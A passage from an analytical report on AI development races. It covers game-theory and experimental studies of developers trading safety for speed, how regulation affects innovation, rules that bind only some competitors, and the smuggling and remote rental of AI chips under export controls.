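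The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer illustrate their argument but don't test it. They describe the race to build the atomic bomb as one that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. Spending then rose to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, and the project went ahead with its first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would have made the project more urgent whatever the estimates.

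The missile race of the 1950s supports the model even less clearly. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. Fear of being behind explains the early rush, but not why the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, since it built most of them after learning that it was ahead.

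### Racing over many rounds

In these models each team sets its safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in which developers can also copy what has worked for others. A developer must complete W steps to win a prize, B. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a small cost for its precautions. An unsafe developer moves r times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Both also earn a little each round from selling products.

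When the prize is large and close, this small income hardly matters, and one can compare the strategies by what they earn from the prize per round:

- Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, so each earns B/2W.
- Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish sooner and may lose it, so each earns (1 − p)r × B/2W.
- When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one earns (1 − p)r × B/W and the safe one earns nothing from the prize.

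The first two lines show that developers as a group do better by being safe when (1 − p)r is less than 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/r. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, p must be above about 33%.

To study whether safe behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate those with higher earnings. The behaviour that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals is more likely to take over. Given the payoffs above, safe behaviour earns more only if 3r(1 − p) is less than 1, so p must be above 1 − 1/(3r). For a speed ratio of 1.5, that threshold is 78%.

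When the chance that unsafe development leads to a setback is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation is needed there. Above 78%, unsafe development is so likely to fail that developers avoid it without being told to. Below 33%, developers gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks, so a rule that slowed them down would make them worse off.

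That last result is based only on the developers' welfare. Han and colleagues found the same three zones when a setback also harms the other competitors, but their model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. A 30% chance of losing its own investment may be a reasonable risk for a business, but imposing a 30% risk on a city would be absurd. The 33% threshold is therefore little help in deciding how much danger a regulator should accept.

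The upper threshold assumes that the careful developer gets no part of the prize even when the unsafe rival fails. If the careful developer collected the prize in that case, the same calculation would lower the threshold from 78% to 54%, and the dilemma would remain over about half the range. How much this matters for AI depends on the kind of failure. If a company's product collapses in a scandal, its competitors get the market, but there is no prize to collect after a disaster that harms everyone.

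Some of the simulated developers do the safety work in the first round and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. Although this kind of retaliation sustains cooperation in many repeated games, it doesn't change the thresholds here, because a rival who skips safety work in the first round takes the lead and keeps it.

Dangerous behaviour spreads much less easily when the finish is far away. In the simulations, the prize is worth 10,000 and the income from products is worth 4 a round. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step and speed matters most. If it takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and developers care more about steady income and about being caught. Safe behaviour then usually prevails, though developers may be more cautious than suits them. If Arbel and Tokson are right that AI has no finish line, the AI race is closer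 to the long race than the short one. But a government that believes the finish is near will still behave as if the race were short.

How often developers skip safety work also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, repeated the simulations on networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much rarer on these networks, but hardly changed on a regular grid where everyone had the same number of rivals. The few companies at the frontier all compete with one another, so they probably resemble the original model more than the unequal networks.

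### People playing the race

Researchers have only recently tested this race on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the task. They paired participants and asked each person to act as a company in a technological race.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately: 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and nobody knew when it would end. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose all their money from the task. The chance of a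 setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 60% for some pairs and 90% for others.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would play Safe more often when the maximum was 90%, and that attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would influence how often people played Unsafe. But participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both maximums, and their choices in the gambling task did not predict how they played. The researchers then added a group with a maximum of 10%, who chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

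The payoffs suggest one reason why the higher maximum made so little difference. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once against such a rival finishes half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Even under the 90% maximum, that player has only a 10% chance of losing it and can expect 99 units. If both players follow this reasoning and choose Unsafe in every round, however, each can expect only 7. The higher maximum does little to discourage the first unsafe choice because a player faces the full risk only by choosing Unsafe in every round.

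Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had played it in the previous round. People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe mainly when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely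 to choose it again. The copying effect also shrank, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. The researchers acknowledge that these are associations found after the fact and don't isolate the effect of one player's move on the next.

The experiment also had no group that played without a rival or for a shared prize, so it cannot show that competition or a winner-takes-all prize made people less careful. It does show that many people take large risks under these conditions, and that raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not make them noticeably more careful.

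### Language models playing the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same two-player game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans averaged 56%, but GPT-5.4-nano's similar average doesn't mean it played as people do, because human players varied enormously while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

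Pham and colleagues also used an evolutionary model of the experiment as a benchmark. At its reference setting, the model predicts Unsafe play about 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60%, and only 2% when it is 90%. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time, with no sharp drop at the highest risk. Claude Opus 5 came closer to the model's predictions, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

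In their instructions to the models, Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Among the models that received all six descriptions, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' own attitudes to risk, measured before the game, had almost no connection with how they played. The low rates of Unsafe play for some models are poor evidence that a company would be safer if it left such decisions to AI, because whoever writes the instructions can largely determine the result.

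It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that they understood the game.

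### From players to companies and states

The participants in the experiment were individuals playing for a bonus of a few pounds. In a company, engineers, managers, lawyers or board members may object to skipping a test, and a state has rival ministries and an electorate. Organisations can also talk to one another, sign contracts, buy insurance, lobby for a rule or hire away a competitor's staff, none of which the players could do. Because the players had no way to agree on restraint, the experiment provides little evidence about whether companies or governments could.

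The players also saw their exact risk of a setback on the screen in every round. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model likewise agree on the risk and know exactly what it is when they cut corners. AI developers have no such figure, and they disagree widely about how large the risk is. This may make a real race worse than the models suggest, because the developers who think the danger is smallest have the least reason to slow down.

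Fernández Domingos and Han designed the experiment so that a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, which let them isolate individual incentives. But AI accidents could also harm customers, competitors and people who have never used the technology. A company might take more risk when others bear part of the harm, or less if it expected lawsuits and a public backlash.

All these games also assume, without testing it, that precautions slow developers down. Some safety work may make a model more reliable and easier to sell, in which case the slowdown is smaller than the one-for-one trade between safety and speed in the original model. Han and colleagues note that repeated unsafe behaviour might also lengthen the race, and that its length could depend on how much people trust AI. In that case, a developer that skips precautions could take longer to reach the prize.

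The models' conclusions depend on numbers that nobody has measured for AI. Raschka's figure of 64 days between an open-weight model and the closed model it matched cannot be converted into a value of D, because nobody knows how many days a given precaution would delay a developer. There is also no reliable estimate of p for the next frontier model. At a speed ratio of 1.5, Han and colleagues would advise against restraining developers if p were 5%, but would consider regulation essential if p were 50%.

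## What happens when a rule binds only some of the competitors?

A rule that binds one developer but not its rivals does that developer little harm if the burden of complying is small. The burden depends heavily on whether the rule requires paperwork, testing before release, or less research.

A company can usually hire people to handle paperwork, such as documentation, risk assessments and legal review, while training continues, so it adds more expense than delay. The exception is when researchers have to do it themselves. *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein's review of research on the European Union's privacy law, mentions a Scandinavian medical consortium that over three years spent more time complying with the law than doing research. The burden is also heavier for small organisations. Abiri reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law, added over $50 billion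 a year to banks' costs, and that 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

Testing takes time as well as money. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment, according to research that Abiri cites. That is two to three times as long as the best open-weight model recently took to match closed models. But a company waiting for permission to release one model can keep training the next. It loses revenue and user feedback, and its research slows only if the rule also covers training or internal use.

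The most direct way to slow a developer is to limit its research, for instance by capping the compute it spends on making models more capable. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a developer that needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the share of the developer's compute that goes to research raises this to 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, and that the developer's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. Four months would still be a long delay in a field where records last a few weeks.

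### What economists have measured

A careful estimate of how regulation affects innovation comes from a study of French labour law. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to separate the effect of the rules from other differences between firms. An earlier draft covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), an American think tank.

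They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms normally innovate more when their export markets grow, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they didn't want to grow past it. Aghion and colleagues fitted an economic model to these patterns and estimated that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The harm was confined to patents for small improvements, because a firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to aim for a major innovation.

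An AI rule that applied only above a certain amount of compute could similarly lead developers to stay just below the threshold. But a frontier developer can't do that without giving up the race, so the French result applies more to firms approaching a threshold than to those far beyond it.

Most other evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, the European privacy law that has applied since May 2018. It restricts how organisations use personal data, which matters to AI developers because they train models on data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half.

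Those numbers are probably far too high. In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that the study had no control group of comparable apps unaffected by the law. Martin and von Grafenstein add that Google was purging low-quality apps at the time, that Apple's store showed no similar pattern, and that Europe accounts for less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue.

Research on AI patents has found smaller effects. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) describes a study of patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to European markets moved towards AI methods that need less data, while AI patenting in the EU fell overall and established firms became more dominant. Martin and von Grafenstein, apparently describing the same research, report that patents for data-saving methods rose by 1.6%, patents for data-intensive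 methods fell by 1.5%, and total AI patenting by EU firms fell by 1.1%.

*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) gives a larger estimate, based on comparing countries under the GDPR with others after the EU announced the law. AI patents fell 10.8% in the GDPR countries relative to the others, according to *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, in which the Bay Area Council, a business group, summarizes what seems to be this study.

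A developer whose work slowed by 5.7% would lose about three weeks in a year, and one that slowed by 10.8% would lose about 39 days. This conversion is rough because a patent count doesn't measure speed and a company may never patent its best methods. Losing three weeks would barely matter if the leader were several months ahead, but it could decide which of the top three or four companies holds the record.

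An average can also hide a change in what firms invent. Surveys of German firms by ZEW, an economic research centre, showed no fall in total innovation up to 2020, but sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms* also found wide differences between industries. In printing, publishing, broadcasting and film, 48% of firms saw the GDPR as an obstacle to innovation, while 15% of firms in information and telecommunication services thought it favoured innovation.

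The German firms became less adventurous, whereas the French rules discouraged only small improvements. This difference matters because a race to the frontier depends on big advances. A rule that adds a fixed cost may not deter ambitious projects, while one that restricts an essential input, such as data, may deter them more than others.

The biggest effect in Martin and von Grafenstein's review is on investment. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 22% to 25% compared with American and earlier trends, mainly because American investors pulled back. If that estimate is right, a rule can slow firms because of what investors expect it to do, whatever compliance costs. Martin and von Grafenstein had expected modest effects at most, but concluded that the GDPR is significantly harming innovation in Europe.

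### The case that rules cost little

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) analyzed 4.7 million European patent applications and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared patenting before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act, and found no absolute fall after any of them. After the GDPR, patents in computer security and cryptography, where privacy technology is concentrated, grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. Among patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, a common sign of quality, growth was higher in the EU, at 71% compared with 44%. They also estimated that strict regulation explains about 2% of the gap between European and American spending on research and development. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding explain far more.

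This is good evidence against blaming Europe's technological weakness mainly on its laws, but it is much weaker evidence about a race. A developer can grow and still lose to one that grows faster. The AI comparison is between average patenting in 2016–2020 and patenting in 2021 alone, when the AI Act was only a proposal. And the 2% estimate uses a general index of product market regulation, which is a poor guide to what an AI safety rule would cost.

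Tomić and Dragičević also dispute that Europe is losing its AI inventors. In each year from 2018 to 2022, European applicants filed more AI patents with US-based inventors than American applicants filed with Europe-based inventors. But the data record where inventors live, so a French researcher who had moved to California would count as an American inventor, and the comparison can't detect the emigration that worries European politicians.

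Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that oversight need not be slow, citing the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress funded it properly and gave it deadlines. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut authorisation time by 40% compared with the usual process. Firms that took part also raised 15% more money. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules slow firms down, but argues that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one.

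These examples show that a government can make oversight much faster, but they compare quick review with slow review, and an unregulated actor faces no review. Abiri makes the more relevant point that a supposedly unregulated rival often has rules of its own. Analysts in China have warned that the country's 2023 rules on generative AI may slow Chinese firms more than Western ones. If both sides' rules are similarly burdensome, neither loses ground by obeying them.

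A company that obeys a rule might also recover the cost by winning customers' trust. Martin and von Grafenstein review research on a company that had to ask its customers again for permission to use their data because of the GDPR. The share who agreed to at least some collection rose from 57% to 72%, though only 3.5% agreed to let the company share their data with others. Such trust helps companies that already have loyal customers more than newcomers that need to get data from someone else. It doesn't help a company compete with a military project, which has no customers.

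### Leaving, or staying for the market

A developer that dislikes a rule may be able to move the regulated activity to a country with looser rules and still sell to customers in the country with strict ones. This is called regulatory arbitrage. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes it as a game. A government regulates what happens inside its borders, and companies comply, move the activity abroad, or withdraw from the market. The government then either tolerates those that moved or extends its rule to cover what they do abroad.

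Moving to avoid a rule is harder for a company that depends on large physical assets or ships goods through ports than for one that delivers its product over the internet. For Google Books, for example, Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and showed extracts to readers in Europe, where the scanning might have been illegal. An AI developer falls somewhere between, because it can't easily move a data centre but can build the next one elsewhere and serve the finished model from anywhere.

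Governments with large markets can regulate companies based elsewhere. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to companies whose systems affect the European market, wherever they are based. Sometimes a company finds it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere, as Apple did when it put the EU's required charging port on iPhones worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare, partly because companies know that governments can extend their rules. Threats to leave are much more common than departures. Abiri cites a survey in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but many things besides regulation draw them to the United States, including easier access to capital.

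Market access gives a government more influence over the sale of a model than over its development. Apple and Meta have both held back AI models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. A company that withholds a model loses some revenue but can still use the model in its own research. It is also unclear whether European copyright law covers training outside the EU, which gives companies a reason to train elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that any jurisdiction will export its AI rules worldwide, because governments consider the technology too important to let foreigners regulate it.

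The rules of a large market can therefore bind otherwise unregulated actors that want to sell there. Others will remain unregulated, and a regulator needs to know how they will respond when their competitors slow down.

### A rule that binds only the leader

The calculation below gives a simplified answer by extending the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to a case they didn't study. The extension and its results are original to this report.

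In their model, safety lowers a team's score, and the team with the highest score wins. In the earlier example, where the capability gap is D = 0.3 and enmity is e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%.

Now suppose a rule requires the leader, but not the follower, to keep a safety level of at least r, and the leader keeps exactly r. As in the original race, the follower gains by overtaking whenever the leader's safety level is above D/e, which is 0.3 here. It overtakes by choosing a safety level just below r − D. The table shows the winner and the approximate risk of disaster when the rule binds only the leader and when it binds both teams.

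| Required safety level, r | Only the leader bound | Both bound |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Leader wins, 70% | Leader wins, 70% |
| 0.4 | Follower wins, 90% | Leader wins, 30% |
| 0.6 | Follower wins, 70% | Leader wins, 10% |
| 0.9 | Follower wins, 40% | Leader wins, 0% |

A weak rule on the leader alone makes the race more dangerous than no rule. At r = 0.4, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.4, just enough to make overtaking worthwhile for the follower. But the follower starts 0.3 behind, so to win it must be 0.3 less careful than the leader, which leaves it with a safety level of only 0.1. The risk of disaster therefore rises from 70% to 90%.

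A strict rule reduces the risk because it slows the leader so much that the follower can win without being reckless. At r = 0.9 the follower can maintain a safety level of 0.6 and still win. The risk of disaster is then about 40%, but the winning team is outside the regulator's control. The leader, which obeyed and lost, would have had strong reasons to move abroad, cheat or lobby against the rule.

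The rule works much better when it binds both teams. If the minimum safety level r is 0.4, the follower can't go below it, so the leader can raise its own level to almost 0.7 and still win. The risk would be the same if the rule bound only the follower, rather than both teams, because the leader cuts corners only for fear that the follower will. Unfortunately, a regulator usually has more power over a leader at home than over a follower abroad.

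At a lower enmity of e = 0.4 and with the same lead, no rule that binds only the leader can reduce the risk. The race is already fairly safe without a rule, because the leader voluntarily chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a risk of 25%. Any stricter requirement on the leader alone lets the follower win, and the risk rises to between 30% and 55%.

These results assume that the highest score always wins. If luck plays a part, as in the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, a slightly slower leader still often wins, and the follower gains less by cutting corners. With their formula, a decisiveness of m = 6 and the original values of D and e, the risk is 61% without a rule. Requiring the leader to keep a safety level of 0.6 lowers it to 53%, and requiring 0.9 lowers it to 37%. At m = 20, requiring 0.4 makes almost no difference. When even tiny leads are nearly certain to win, a safety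 requirement can again increase the risk. At m = 50, where a gap of 0.05 wins 92% of the time, requiring 0.4 raises the risk from 75% to 84%.

A weak rule that binds only one team backfires only when the race is very close to winner-takes-all. In a race further from that extreme, it helps a little, but much less than a rule that binds both teams.

### When one lab slows down alone

Gan reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Three labs each choose how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. Each devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and a catastrophe can begin at any lab, including one that is losing.

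The labs compete for commercial leadership, which is worth half of the industry's total value at the end of the race. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%. A lab that arrives a year before two equal rivals therefore wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

The three labs also share the danger, because a catastrophe at one wipes out all of them. Going slower usually reduces this danger. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab understands more about safety by the time it has its most powerful models. But it also spends longer with each dangerous model along the way.

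Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it, and calls this amount the hurdle. Danger here means cumulative hazard, H, a running total of risk that gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. The hurdle for a single lab follows in three steps:

1. A month's delay costs the lab 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money arrives later.
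2. The delay costs it another 2.5% because rivals become more likely to win the prize. The total cost is 2.75%.
3. When only one of three labs slows down, the industry gets only a third of the reduction in hazard that it would get if all three did. The lab will therefore slow down alone only if a month's delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 0.083.

If a common rule makes all three labs wait a month, nobody's odds of winning change and everyone gets the whole reduction in hazard. The only loss is the 0.25% from waiting, so the reduction needed to justify the wait falls from 0.083 to 0.0025. The higher threshold for waiting alone is why labs that would all benefit from a slower race don't slow down individually.

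In Gan's main case, racing labs put 50% of their compute into research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint payoff would nearly halt research, cutting it to 0.06% of compute. The labs would then take 69 months to finish, and the risk would fall to 6%. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47%.

Gan then lets one lab adopt a limit by itself while the other two respond in their own interest.

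| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk under a common rule | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab almost stops its research, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, because each has only one close competitor left. One lab's restraint then achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab's own slowdown. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not responded.

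This result is more encouraging than the bound-leader illustration, where restraint could raise the risk. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the danger, so one careful lab reduces it no matter who wins, whereas in the Armstrong model only the winner's caution affects the risk. Real AI development probably involves some of both kinds of risk.

The rivals in Gan's model won't always slow down, however. When one lab changes its speed slightly, whether they slow down or speed up depends on how large the prize is compared with what the labs would keep anyway. With a smaller prize, they would speed up. A lab that holds back also gives up most of its chance at the prize. That makes a solitary pledge hard to keep, as Anthropic's decision to drop its own pause pledge suggests. Even if all three labs promised to go slowly, each would gain by breaking the promise.

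A safety rule doesn't necessarily slow the race. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not address speed. Gan estimates that if a similar agreement made every lab raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also raise their research from 50% to 75%, which would offset part of the benefit. With the same share for safety and a common limit on research, the risk would be 4%.

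None of these percentages is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the size of the prize. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then chose a strength of competition that would produce this behaviour, so the model can't show that competition is really that strong. The model also leaves out labs' income from customers and their ability to change speed when they see a rival pull ahead.

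Gan repeated the main calculation with a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the main case. A racing lab's hurdle is about seven times as high as under a common rule, down from 33 times. Competition for the prize explains 44% of the extra risk, down from 65%, averaged over two methods of calculation. The rest arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. Gan reports the effect of one lab's restraint only for the 75% case, so the 27% figure may not hold at 25%.

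At still lower risks, the prize stops mattering. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe, though these estimates are not for a race at full speed. Below about 12%, labs in Gan's model would spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize, because they prefer earlier returns and they bear only part of the danger. A common rule would still slow them down. At a risk of 10%, an extra month's wait for all three labs would cut cumulative hazard by 0.0063, two and a half times their loss from waiting.

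## Could a black market in chips and models keep up with the legal frontier?

A developer who escapes the rules still needs chips, computing time or a model to copy. The black market in AI is the part of this trade that breaks a law, an export control or a contract, and the race argument depends on it supplying enough for a serious attempt at the frontier. The best test so far is the American export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. They show how much gets past a government that is trying to keep a valuable input from its rivals, although they aren't safety rules.

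### Smuggled chips

Sending controlled chips to China without a licence is a crime in the United States, but selling them inside China is legal, so smugglers have to hide the export but can sell the chips fairly openly once they arrive. In 2023, the Washington think tank CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or perhaps a few thousand. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimates that the number for 2024 was probably around 140,000, though it could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At 140,000, smuggling would have supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year.

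Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. It counts in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI estimated the flow in two ways, from the chips smugglers diverted and from the chips resold in China. For the first estimate, the researchers started with court documents and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000. For the resale estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000.

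The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the upper end, smuggling would have supplied most of the AI compute in China.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, so Epoch AI listed the other 50,000 as allegedly missing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors unsealed a new indictment on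 8 December that accuses defendants in the Supermicro case of diverting servers partly for Megaspeed and its customers. If they are right, the list may count some chips twice.

The estimated total is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the end of 2025, but no single buyer had all of it. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. In one of the larger deals that journalists described, a Chinese maker of electrical appliances bought 2,400 H100s, equivalent to less than half a percent of xAI's compute, for $120 million.

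The appliance company paid $50,000 per chip, including the servers. Epoch AI thinks black-market prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Even so, chips were not desperately scarce in China, at least in 2024. CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent there than in the United States.

Enforcement was weak relative to the money to be made from smuggling. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had about $55 million a year to do so. Stricter controls also made smuggling more attractive. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally over the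 next three months. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling for all of 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024.

The authorities have since brought bigger cases. Besides the Supermicro prosecution, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a Californian company owner. These cases may have reduced smuggling, but nobody has published an estimate for 2026 that would show it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that the company had broken no trade laws, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

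### Rented computing abroad

Chinese developers can use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country. Epoch AI described this in April 2026 as generally permitted, apart from certain uses and sanctioned customers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that rented chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the open-weight model that came out 64 days after a closed model reached the same score. So the follower closest to the frontier got there partly by renting chips abroad, which was mostly legal.

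The United States then restricted that trade with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Its aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

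KIberblick puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. That is roughly a thousandth of xAI's compute at the end of 2025, enough for many businesses but far too little to compete at the frontier. Permission is a bigger obstacle than price. In late November, the B300, a still newer chip, rented for $7.19 an hour, so renting 330 of them for a year would have cost about $21 million.

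Developers quickly reported delays. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with Moonshot said the company expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas compute. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, might have to postpone its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, to 2027. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

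Anonymous sources made the statements about Moonshot and Z.AI within days of the rule taking effect, and the statements are mostly predictions. But they suggest how much the companies had come to depend on foreign data centres. If, as Gan assumes, a quarter of the compute gives half the pace, a doubled interval would mean Moonshot had lost roughly three quarters of its research compute.

### Distillation

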